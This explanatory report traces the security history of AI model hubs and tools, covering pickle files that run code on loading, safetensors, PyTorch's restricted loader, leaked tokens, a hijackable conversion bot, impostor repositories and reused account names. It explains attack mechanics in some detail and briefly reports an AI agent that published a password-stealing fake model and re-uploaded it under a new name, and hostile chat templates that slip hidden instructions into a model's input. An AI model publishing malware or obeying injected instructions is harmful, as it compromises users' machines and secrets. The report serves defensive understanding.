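# How security has developed in AI development tools and model-hosting platforms

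## What model hubs and AI development tools are, and what securing them means

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish AI models and datasets for others to download. Hugging Face is the largest, and *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its download history, reports that it has been the main worldwide platform for sharing models since 2019. The site also hosts Spaces, interactive applications that run in the browser. Each model, dataset and Space is stored in a repository, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes as a versioned store with a history of every change. Hugging Face began as an independent company, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, noted its purchase by the chipmaker Nvidia.

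AI development tools are programs for using downloaded models: libraries that load them, servers that use them to answer requests, and agent tools that let them act on a computer. Most are open source. Many began in research groups whose members shared files with colleagues, and companies and hobbyists adopted them before the developers had done much to secure them.

The worst outcome for a user is usually code execution, in which an attacker runs their own instructions on the user's machine. The attacker can then copy passwords, read private data or publish under the user's name. Attackers often get in through an artefact, meaning any file or bundle that people publish and reuse, such as a model, dataset or software package.

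### The size of the hubs

Düzgün (2026) scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389 (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) gives totals of 2.43 million in January and 2.96 million in August. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025.

The company's autumn report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), also counts a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. Users created about two million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, or some 6,600 a day, which is too many for any staff to read by hand. Software agents made roughly one in seven of the new repositories in September.

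Other hubs are much smaller than Hugging Face. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found 192,556 repositories on OpenCSG and 68,736 on ModelScope, when Hugging Face had 2.1 million. PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, which serve particular families of software, listed 26 and 16.

Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. In the August figures that theCUBE Research reported, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. One of these, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small and fairly old model that turns sentences into numbers so that programs can compare them. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. By comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, one of the more prominent releases of the autumn, had 2.44 million total downloads by the end of November,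 according to 凤凰网.

The gap has more to do with automation than popularity. Small models are built into products and data pipelines that repeatedly download the same file. Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, its public downloads field covers only the previous 30 days. Totals also vary by source. Alibaba credited its Qwen models with more than 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), whereas theCUBE Research gives about 2 billion over seven months.

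Download counts can also be manipulated. The Hacker News (2026) described a malicious repository that showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a number probably inflated to make the repository look trustworthy. A high count is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked a file. Because downloads are concentrated, defenders could cover nearly all real traffic by closely inspecting a few tens of thousands of repositories. But an attacker who took over just one of the most downloaded repositories would reach an enormous number of machines.

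### From the hub to the user

Suppose a developer wants to add a question-answering assistant to a company's website. The developer starts by searching the hub, where each model's address begins with a namespace, the name of the account or organisation that published it. The developer has to trust that the namespace belongs to the laboratory it appears to, and that nobody has hijacked the account. Siddiq and colleagues describe this trust as circular. Users trust the platform and its default settings, the platform's staff trust contributors to publish safely, and contributors depend on the platform to isolate and verify what they upload, so each party can end up relying on a check that no one makes.

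Next, a program copies the repository to the developer's disk. If the publisher has restricted access to the model, the program presents an access token, a secret string that lets it act on behalf of an account. The developer now also relies on the network, any mirror the company keeps, and the local cache where the files stay for later use. Siddiq and colleagues include tampering along this route among their three attack scenarios. Such tampering is hard to detect because the original on the hub stays clean. A repository can also change, so the same address may deliver different files next month unless the developer requests a specific version.

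Loading turns the stored files back into a working model in memory. Python developers usually do this with the Transformers library, which Hugging Face maintains, and often use PyTorch with it to do the arithmetic. People who run models on their own computers tend to use llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio, all of which Hugging Face lists as compatible apps. During loading, the developer's machine acts for the first time on material that a stranger wrote, and it has access to the developer's files and keys.

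The developer will probably adjust the model on company documents before release. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow, records the settings and results of each attempt and can store the finished models for colleagues. It normally runs as a shared server. Team members now have to trust people inside the company. They depend on everyone else who can write to the tracker, and on whoever set it up to have kept outsiders away.

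To offer the assistant to customers, the developer installs an inference server such as vLLM, which keeps the model in memory and answers requests over a network. The developer, who already relied on strangers' files, now also runs a server that accepts strangers' requests. Customers trust the developer with whatever they type. If the developer rents space on a hosting platform, it and its customers also need tenant isolation, which prevents the platform's tenants from reaching one another's code and data.

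The last step, which is optional but increasingly common, is to use an agent tool such as OpenClaw to connect the model to files, online services and the command line, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Add-ons for these tools, called skills, come from public registries. The Next Web (2026) names ClawHub as the registry for OpenClaw. Each skill is another artefact whose author the developer has probably never met. The model's output, which a person would once have read and judged, can now trigger actions, so anyone who can influence what the model reads gains some influence over the machine.

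### What a model repository contains

People speak of downloading "a model", but a repository holds several kinds of file, and they carry different risks.

| Part | What it holds | Can it cause code to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Yes on loading, if the file is in the pickle format; safetensors and GGUF have no such feature |
| Configuration | The model's size, layer types and other settings | Not by itself, but it can direct the loading library to Python files |
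| Tokenizer | The rules that cut text into the units the model processes | Usually plain data; some repositories supply Python code for it |
| Chat template | A small program that arranges a conversation into a single text | Yes, at every reply, though usually within narrow limits |
| Optional Python code | Custom parts of the model's design | Yes, with all the rights of the user who loads it |

What a weights file contains depends on its format. Pickle is Python's built-in storage format, and its files are small programs that run when someone loads them. Safetensors files store only numbers and a short description of them. GGUF, the usual format on personal computers, packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. GGUF loaders read only the parts of the file that the header lists, so extra data can sit unnoticed after the last block of numbers, as Düzgün explains. The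 safetensors loader rejects files with such extra data. An attacker would still need another way to extract and run the hidden data.

A configuration file can describe a model made of standard layers, but a research group that invents a new way of encoding word order has to ship the optional Python code for it too, or every user would have to rewrite it. Transformers runs such code only if the user turns on a setting named `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same powers as any other program the user starts. An entry in the configuration file can name Python files in the repository for the library to run before it reads any weights, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes. A safe weight format therefore does not protect the user from this code.

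Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. That share understates how often users encounter such code, because new and much-discussed designs are the most likely to need it. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. Across the five hubs, the researchers found that loading a model could reach 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files, and that the rest were leftovers and side scripts.

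The chat template gets too little attention. Before each reply, the software passes the whole conversation through it to produce the exact text the model reads. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, run the template in a restricted engine where the known tricks for reaching the operating system do not work. A hostile template can still add instructions hidden from the user to the conversation. Whether that does damage depends on what happens next, particularly whether a person or an agent carries out what the model proposes.

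### Three practices

Securing this chain involves three kinds of work, which different people tend to do.

Access control determines who can do what. It covers logins, the permissions of access tokens and team members, and the isolation of tenants. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) records two improvements. Since 8 June 2026, a company's automated build system has been able to publish models by proving its identity to the hub, so it does not need to store a token that someone could steal. Four days later the hub introduced service accounts, which belong to an organisation rather than an employee. Their tokens give access only to what a given task needs, which limits what a thief could do with one.

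Verifying an artefact means checking whether the file is unaltered, who made it, and whether it is safe to load. To check that a file is unaltered, a program can compute a short fingerprint of its contents and compare it with the one the publisher gave. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key or identity approved exactly those bytes. Provenance is a record of where the file came from and how it was made. The choice of file format affects whether a file is safe to load, and programs called scanners inspect uploaded files and flag those that look malicious.

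A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds malicious code and publishes the result under their own account as an improved version. The download would arrive intact, and a signature would correctly identify the attacker as the publisher. In another of their scenarios, the attacker hijacks a respected account, so even the publisher's name would look trustworthy. Conversely, an anonymous file in a format that holds no executable code may be safe to load, although the model could still behave badly.

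Vulnerability management deals with mistakes in the software itself. Someone reports a flaw to the maintainers, and it receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The maintainers then release a fixed version, and users install it. Maintainers cannot do this last step for users, so a flaw in a loading library remains on every laptop and server whose owner has not updated, whereas a hub can fix its own website for everyone in an afternoon. Attackers also learn of the flaw when it is published, so the period between the release and a user's update can be more dangerous than the period before the release.

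### Stages of a safeguard and levels of harm

A safeguard can exist for years without protecting many people, so which of four stages it has reached is a better guide to its effect than when it was invented. At the *warned* stage, someone has published the risk, but users have to protect themselves. Protection is *available* when users can switch it on, *default* when it is on unless they switch it off, and *enforced* when they cannot switch it off. Siddiq and colleagues' comparison of hubs similarly separates what a platform guarantees from safeguards that rely on users' awareness or goodwill.

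Harm has three levels. In a *demonstration*, researchers show that an attack works. A *hostile upload* is an artefact that an attacker has published for others to find. A *confirmed compromise* requires evidence that the attacker entered a victim's system.

Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, illustrates both scales. A website that only tells its members that thieves steal passwords has reached *warned*. If members can turn on the second factor in their settings, as careful ones will in practice, it is *available*. If the site turns it on for every new account, it is the *default*, which also protects people who never open the settings page. It is *enforced* once nobody can log in without it. On the harm scale, a researcher who gets into a test account using only a leaked password has given a demonstration. A criminal who puts a fake login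 page online has made the equivalent of a hostile upload, whether or not anyone is fooled. The compromise is confirmed when the site's logs show that the criminal got into a member's account.

Neither scale measures everything. The stages describe how many people a safeguard reaches, not how strong it is. A site may enforce login codes sent by text message and still lose accounts to a fake login page that passes each code on within seconds. A stage may also apply to only some users. Hugging Face's service accounts, for example, are *available* only to organisations on its Enterprise plan.

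The level of harm assigned to a case depends on the evidence, which is often limited. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article reports 2,428 downloads of five malicious models and notes that fewer people may have been affected. A download does not prove that anyone ran the file or that the attack succeeded, so on these figures alone the case is a hostile upload. A lack of confirmed compromises also does not establish that an attack has claimed no victims, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about break-ins and many never learn how an intruder got in.

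## 2011 to 2023: model files that can run code, and a format that cannot

The weakness with the longest public record in this software is in the weights file itself. For years, people usually shared models as pickle files, and loading a pickle runs a small program that the file's author wrote. Python programmers knew this before model hubs existed. Safetensors, a format that contains no code to run, appeared in September 2022. Few popular new models now come as pickles, but many older ones still do.

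### How a program reads a pickle

A program holds a trained model in memory as Python objects, including tables of numbers, the layers that use them, and settings. To save the model, it converts these objects into a sequence of bytes from which another program can rebuild them. Many formats store a description of the data, but a pickle stores instructions for rebuilding it. A small interpreter included with Python, called the pickle machine, carries out these instructions in order.

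*Sour Pickles* (Slaviero, 2011) divides the machine into three parts. The engine reads the instructions. The stack is a pile of values, and instructions add values to the top or take them off. The memo is a row of numbered slots that store values later instructions need again. The last instruction is always STOP, which returns the value on top of the stack as the finished object.

Most instructions only put a number or text on the stack, or gather such values into a list. The two exceptions are GLOBAL, which finds a Python function or class by name and puts it on the stack, and REDUCE, which takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result in their place.

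The table below traces a harmless file, simplified from an example in *Never a dill moment*, a March 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits. The file stores a list containing the number 1, but someone has added a few instructions at the front.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Finds Python's `print` function | `print` |
| Text, then TUPLE | Adds the text "Hello World!" and wraps it up as arguments | `print`, arguments |
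| REDUCE | Calls `print` with the text, so the greeting appears on the screen | An empty result |
| POP | Discards the result | Nothing |
| EMPTY_LIST | Starts a list | An empty list |
| Number, then APPEND | Adds the number 1 to the list | A list holding 1 |
| STOP | Returns the list to the program | Nothing |

The program that loaded the file gets exactly the list it expected. If the file had called a function that displays nothing, instead of `print`, the user would have no reason to suspect that anything else had happened.

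Calling functions is a normal part of the pickle format. A Python class can have a method named `__reduce__`, which specifies a function and the arguments needed to rebuild an object of that class. Python writes both into the pickle and calls the function when it loads the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor, a table of numbers, whose class names a function that reads weights from a file. This lets pickle restore types of objects that Python's developers did not know about. But pickle records a call that deletes a folder the same way as one that rebuilds a tensor, as a function name followed by arguments.

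The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but Trail of Bits explain that it does not need them to do harm, because a single call can pass text to the full Python interpreter. GLOBAL is dangerous even without REDUCE, because importing a Python module runs the code in that module. All of this happens during loading, so inspecting the model afterwards is too late to prevent harm. Pickles can also be hard to recognise. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DITTO* that AI libraries often pack them inside archives such as ZIP files, then find and run them when a user loads the model.

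### Two decades of warnings

Python's official warning against loading data from untrusted sources is older than the attacks that made it famous. Early versions of the language refused to call a function during loading unless a programmer had marked it as safe. In January 2003, van Rossum and Peters (2003) announced the removal of these checks in *PEP 307*, a design document for the language. They wrote that nobody had done the audit needed to show that the checks worked, and that known bugs made them easy to get around. They thought it better for people to know that a format was insecure than to trust a protection no one had examined. The warning, a single sentence, replaced the checks.

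Pickle's safety depended on developers reading its documentation. *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (Made of Bugs, 2011) describes a server, found that March, that accepted pickles over the network. It loaded each visitor's login token before checking the token's signature, so an attacker could run code without logging in. Few of the writer's friends, when asked, knew how easy such an attack was. Slaviero, who presented *Sour Pickles* at the Black Hat security conference that August, had met developers who did not know of the flaw and others who assumed that nobody could alter their files. A model downloaded from a hub is open to all three routes of attack that the paper lists: a dishonest sender, someone who intercepts the file on its way, and someone who changes it in storage.

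More warnings followed steadily, including Gaynor's 2014 conference talk, *Pickles are for Delis, not Software*, and Sangaline's 2017 article, *Dangerous Pickles*. Most addressed Python programmers in general.

NumPy, a widely used scientific library for handling arrays of numbers, used pickle for some of its files and did more than warn about the risk. Harris's *NumPy 1.16.3 release*, from April 2019, announced that the library would no longer load a pickle unless the user asked it to. The maintainers made the change in response to a CVE, which Launchpad's *CVE 2019-6446* marks as disputed because people may have good reasons to load pickles from sources they trust. The maintainers could accept that argument and still change the default, since users could switch pickle loading back on.

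Trail of Bits brought the warning to AI developers. None of the machine-learning libraries its staff inspected restricted what a pickle could call. They altered a model from an official PyTorch tutorial so that loading it would list the files in the current folder and send them to a remote server. They also released Fickling, a program that translates a pickle into readable Python without running it.

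They had reported their concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub on 25 January 2021. Two days later, the maintainers replied that they would consider adding warnings. They checked models on PyTorch Hub for quality and usefulness, but did not carefully audit the code or look into who published it. They considered users responsible for deciding which models to trust. By this point the danger had been public for 18 years and had been demonstrated on an ordinary model, but PyTorch users were still at the *warned* stage.

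### Why researchers kept the format

Convenience was a large part of pickle's appeal. It comes with Python, so there is nothing to install. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows how to save a tensor with one function and load it with another, and the same two functions work on tensors nested in lists and dictionaries. Sangaline, while warning readers against the format, admitted that it was "pretty great" and worked with nearly anything.

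Researchers who invent a new kind of layer can also pickle the whole model, including the custom parts, without first designing a file format. The same flexibility makes it easy to pause a long training run and resume it later.

These are better reasons to use pickle inside a laboratory than to publish pickle files, because people who download a model mostly need its weights. Trail of Bits pointed out in 2021 that PyTorch could already save the weights as a plain dictionary, separate from the objects around them. It called moving away from pickle "an easy win", which the later figures suggest was optimistic.

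Habit and ignorance probably explain much of the rest. PyTorch used pickle by default, so tutorials and existing code did too. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, security specialists knew about the danger but most people in machine learning did not. The risk was also smaller when the field was small. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the risk as acceptable in the early days but unacceptable once sharing models openly became central to the field.

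### Safetensors: a length, a header and raw numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

Suppose a model contains one tensor named "embeddings", with 10 rows and 100 columns, and each number takes up four bytes. The header gives its shape as 10 by 100, its start as 0 and its end as 4,000. Before using the data, the loader checks that

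end − start = number of entries × bytes per entry

which here means 4,000 − 0 = (10 × 100) × 4. It also checks that each tensor starts where the previous one ended. Then it makes the bytes available to the program as a table of numbers.

Nothing in this process can call a function. An attacker could name a tensor after a Python command, but the loader would treat the name as a label. The header is limited to 100 MB so that an attacker cannot stall the loader with enormous JSON.

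However, the program loading the file must already include instructions for how the layers fit together, so unusual designs still need custom Python code.

The format also gave developers reasons to switch that had nothing to do with security, which most earlier advice about pickle had not done. Its header gives the exact position of every tensor, so a program can load only the ones it needs, as *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes. This helps when a model is too large for one processor. EleutherAI said loading on an ordinary processor was around 100 times faster than before.

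### The audit of March 2023

Before relying on the format, Hugging Face, the AI company Stability AI and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, hired Trail of Bits to check it independently. Two consultants examined the code from 20 to 24 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings. It rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and left one unrated.

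The most notable finding was that the loader checked that tensors followed one another but allowed extra data after the last one. An attacker could therefore build a file valid in two formats, which one program would read as a harmless safetensors model and another as a different model with a hidden flaw. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their PDF report double as a ZIP archive containing four such files. Hugging Face responded by changing the loader to reject extra data.

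The second medium-severity finding was that, with large enough dimensions, the multiplication in the size check could exceed the largest number the computer could hold and give a wrong answer that happened to match. This could crash the program, but it did not let an attacker run code. The third was that Hugging Face had hardly tested the library on deliberately malformed files.

If a file's JSON header lists the same name twice, some JSON readers keep the first entry and others keep the last, so two programs could load different models from the same file. Hugging Face's own loader rejected such headers, but other people had already written loaders that accepted them. The auditors recommended replacing JSON in the format's next version. Hugging Face improved the documentation instead, and the format still had a JSON header in 2026.

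The unrated finding concerned a script that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. The script loaded the old file as an ordinary pickle, so a malicious model could run code on the machine doing the conversion. The auditors did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers and could not judge how serious this was. The company added a warning and a confirmation message, and researchers later showed that they could hijack its hosted conversion service.

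By 26 April Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It also fixed the tenth, about tensors with no entries, but undid the fix because PyTorch produces such tensors in legitimate models.

EleutherAI's announcement said that the auditors had found no critical flaw that let an attacker run code. That was a fair description of the loader, but the announcement did not mention the conversion script. Five days is also a short time for an audit, and Dahlgren and colleagues cautioned that their list might be incomplete. The design is stronger evidence of safety than the audit, because a loader that only reads a header and copies numbers leaves very little for an attacker to exploit.

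Because of this result, the three organisations decided to make safetensors their default. Transformers already loaded safetensors files where available if the user had installed the safetensors library. Hugging Face would now install the library with Transformers, and would make safetensors the default format for saving models a few months later, once enough users had software that could read the files.

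### PyTorch's restricted loader

A new format does not help people who still have to load old files, so PyTorch developed a restricted loader that reads pickles but permits only certain operations. Users turn it on with the `weights_only` setting. According to PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the first version accepted only basic Python values, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's own types for tensors and their storage. In the example with the greeting, loading would stop at the first instruction because `print` is not on the list.

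This is an allowlist, similar in spirit to the checks that Python's developers had abandoned in 2003. It had a better chance of working because PyTorch's developers only had to examine the few functions needed to rebuild tensors, whereas the old checks had to cover any class that a programmer might mark as safe. Van Rossum and Peters's objection still applied to those functions and to the loader itself, and Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* records that the setting did not reliably stop malicious files before PyTorch 2.6.

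Published dates for the loader differ. Kellas and colleagues say it was introduced in November 2022 and became the default in November 2024. PyTorch released version 1.13, which introduced the loader, on 28 October 2022 (PyTorch, 2022), and version 2.6, which made it the default, on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). The November 2024 date may refer to PyTorch's nightly test builds, which had the new default before the official release.

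The safeguard therefore became the default 27 months after it was first available. PyTorch changed its default almost six years after NumPy did, and four years after Trail of Bits wrote to PyTorch's maintainers. The change took so long because it was bound to break working programs. The developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* that plain collections of weights would load as before, but models saved as whole Python objects would fail. Files containing NumPy arrays or specialised tensors would load only after the user approved the extra functions they needed. PyTorch had been warning users about the change since version 2.4.

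mikaylagawarecki argued for going ahead by citing a ByteDance intern who had attacked large training runs, partly by hiding code in saved copies of models. The attacker was a colleague, so even the old practice of trusting files from one's own group had not been safe.

A user can switch off PyTorch's restricted loader with one setting, and a library can do it for them. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list of allowed functions. Someone who loads a Flair model may never learn that PyTorch has a safer mode.

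### How far the change has gone

Kellas and colleagues measured what Hugging Face users were downloading at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They took the 2023 figures from two existing datasets and collected the last three sets themselves. They counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, which numbered 2,296 at the start and 16,661 at the end. They identified formats by file extension.

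In March 2025, two and a half years after the release of safetensors, 44.9% of these repositories still contained pickle files. Repositories that offered only pickles had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded on the site. Over 500 of their models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. Repositories with both formats had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, and both download totals were still growing.

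The figure for repositories with both formats overstates the danger, because software that prefers safetensors will not load the pickle file. Pickle-only repositories have no safetensors file to load instead, so the 400 million figure is a better measure of how many downloads still depended on pickle.

The researchers then asked how many of those files the restricted loader could handle. They took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and used Fickling to list the functions that each file would call. Files from 74 repositories failed to download or could not be analysed, which left 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one file called a function that PyTorch's list did not permit. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in total in the final month.

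About 85% of the popular pickle-only repositories could have used the restricted loader without changes, although it did not become the default until 2025. The rest called a total of 36 functions that the loader did not allow, many from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall for these exceptions. It makes a separate allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues note that 36 of the 51 harmless models it could not load were YOLO models, which detect objects in images. Some of these use general-purpose Python functions that an attacker could also exploit, so any list of permitted names that lets them load would also let some attacks through.

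Converting old files would remove the problem, and Hugging Face has a tool that does this automatically. It sends the repository's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept with a click. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* that many moves to safetensors came from this tool, but that most developers ignored its requests. They also found developers who were eager to learn about the format but had trouble using it. Kellas and colleagues observed that even a successful conversion often leaves the pickle file in place so that older programs can still use it.

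Pickles are much less common in new models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickles, for a total of 9,544 files. The most popular of these files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The 44.9% and 9.3% figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study counted popular repositories of any age and the later one counted only new ones. Qin and colleagues also checked doubtful files individually instead of relying on their extensions. The two results do suggest that most people who publish models have moved away from pickle, while older repositories change slowly. Because some of the most downloaded models are old, pickle's share of actual use is probably well above its share of new releases.

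On 8 April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced that it had taken over safetensors, which was meant to change how PyTorch models are saved, from Hugging Face. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects and now holds the safetensors trademark and code repository. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work, and they are discussing with PyTorch's developers whether PyTorch could save models in the format.

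PyTorch has also become more careful about code from its own hub, which its maintainers once left users to judge for themselves. According to *pypi torch 2.11.0*, PyTorch's notes for a March 2026 release, the library used to run code from unfamiliar repositories after only a warning, but now asks the user for permission first. In July, PyTorch (2026) released version 2.13, whose standard loading function can read safetensors files without a separate library. The standard saving function still writes a pickle by default.

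## From 2023: leaked tokens, impostors and reused names

Safetensors limits what a downloaded file can do, but it does not stop a stranger from replacing the file. From late 2023, researchers found several ways to publish under a respected laboratory's name without breaking into the hub. Some required only a token that an employee had left in public code, or a name its owner had given up.

### Who may change a model

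On Hugging Face, users control everything in their own namespace. An organisation gives each member a role, and only some roles allow changes. Anyone with write access can publish a new version without a second person's approval.

Programs log in with access tokens instead of passwords. A read token lets a program download whatever the token's owner can see, including private models. A write token also lets it upload, edit and delete files. In 2023 an ordinary token covered everything its owner could reach, so an employee's personal write token could often change the employer's models. Anyone who has a token can use it without the owner's password or second login factor.

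People without write access can only send the owner a pull request. Bots also send pull requests, using their own tokens. An owner can read a proposed change to a text file, but a change to the weights appears only as different numbers, so in practice the owner has to rely heavily on who proposed it.

### Tokens in public code

Developers sometimes paste a token into a script while testing it and later publish the script with the token still in it. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, searched Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for text in the format of a Hugging Face token. Lanyado ran the search in November 2023 for the security company Lasso, then queried Hugging Face's servers to find out which tokens still worked, who owned them and what they could access.

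The 1,681 working tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, but only 77 could write to an organisation's repositories. Those 77 are the most worrying because they included full access to the accounts that publish Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, whose models had millions of downloads. To prove this, Lanyado created a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. Other tokens allowed changes to 14 popular datasets, and together the tokens gave access to more than 10,000 private models.

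Lanyado also found a flaw in how Hugging Face had retired an older type of token that belonged to a whole organisation. Hugging Face's Python library rejected these tokens, but users could edit the library because it runs on their own computers. Lanyado made a small edit and used an old token to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face then fixed its servers to reject such requests.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others cancelled their exposed tokens on the day Lanyado told them. The search was a demonstration, and Lanyado reported no sign that criminals had used the tokens first. But others could have found the tokens the same way, because Lanyado used the two sites' public search functions.

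Lanyado advised Hugging Face to look for leaked tokens continuously and cancel them, as GitHub already did with its own. Hugging Face announced in a May 2024 security notice that it had expanded a system for doing this. It had also made the default a fine-grained token, which its owner can restrict to particular repositories and actions. That September it added TruffleHog, a program that checks uploads for many kinds of secret and alerts the owner.

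Leaks continued. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, ModelScope and Replicate, a platform that runs models for paying users. In data collected between September 2024 and December 2025, it found 3,418 different secrets in 4,846 applications. Only 125 were Hugging Face keys, and the others included encryption keys and passwords for cloud services. The total of 3,418 is not comparable with Lanyado's, which covered only Hugging Face tokens that still worked, but it shows that scanning had left many secrets in place.

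A check of the source code would miss some of these secrets. An official Replicate application had a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate's team inside its container image (the package of software that the platform runs). Gu and colleagues found the same token in 76 more applications because other developers had built on that image.

Secrets also appeared in the logs that applications write while running. On Hugging Face, anyone could read the logs of public applications, and the company hid its own tokens there but not those of other services. The researchers' software flagged 936 applications that stored secrets the way Hugging Face recommends but had code that might print them. Manual checks of a sample of 500 confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 175 across all 936.

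### The bot that made models safer

In March 2023 Trail of Bits pointed out that Hugging Face's script for converting models to safetensors loaded the old pickle file to convert it. The company's live conversion service had the same weakness, and in February 2024 HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could exploit it there.

Anyone could give the conversion service the address of a public repository that contained a PyTorch model. The service loaded the model, saved a safetensors copy and sent the owner a pull request from an official account named SFconvertbot. Researchers at HiddenLayer, a security company, submitted their own model with code hidden in it, and the service ran the code. The service compared the sizes of the old and new files only after loading the old one, so the hidden code could have disabled the comparison first.

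The bot's token was stored in the same environment, and the researchers confirmed that their code could contact an outside server from there. An attacker could therefore have copied the token and sent pull requests to any repository in the bot's name. The researchers stopped before taking the token. They also argued that an attacker could stay in the service and alter every model that later users converted. The evidence for this is weaker because they tested it only on their own imitation of the service.

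Model owners had good reason to accept the bot's proposals, which came from Hugging Face and offered a security improvement. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Microsoft and Google had accepted some of them. One Google model was downloaded 3.8 million times in a month, and the only pull request its owners had accepted was the bot's. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model, but could not rule out that someone had used the flaw earlier.

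The format was still safe. The danger came from running strangers' files in the same environment as a token that users across the hub trusted. Loading each file in isolation and keeping the token elsewhere would have given an attacker much less access.

### Lookalikes and impostors

An attacker can also choose a name that users will mistake for a familiar one, perhaps by changing a letter or adding a plausible ending. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) warned that this risk could be greater for models than for ordinary software, because each major new model leads to a group of names that users do not yet know.

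*Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*, a 2025 conference paper cited in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), is about such lookalikes. A similar name alone is weak evidence of bad intent, because people who adapt a model usually keep part of its name to show where it came from.

Most impostors in 2026 used the correctly spelled name of a well-known model under an account unconnected to its developer. In March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) described a repository that posed as one of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. It contained no real weights, only a small pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. The repository had 108 downloads in three days before its removal.

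A larger campaign using the same disguise began in September. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security had found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories posed as small Qwen2 models for testing and targeted people who run AI servers with powerful graphics processors. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the repository's Python code ran before any model loaded. The code installed a program that used the processors to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also installed a backdoor.

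The most popular fake, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but new accounts are free, and 19 more repositories appeared within days. ThreatRoundup describes a similar case in November, when an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys, then returned five hours later under a new name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day.

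Pluto Security found stronger evidence of break-ins than download counts provide. Antipov reports that the company estimated the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had noticed. Machines were therefore very likely compromised, although the article does not identify a victim.

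Impostors do not always imitate a model. In December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* on fake pages that steered visitors towards data-stealing software.

### When a name changes hands

Checking the account name carefully does not help if the name has a new owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Both work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

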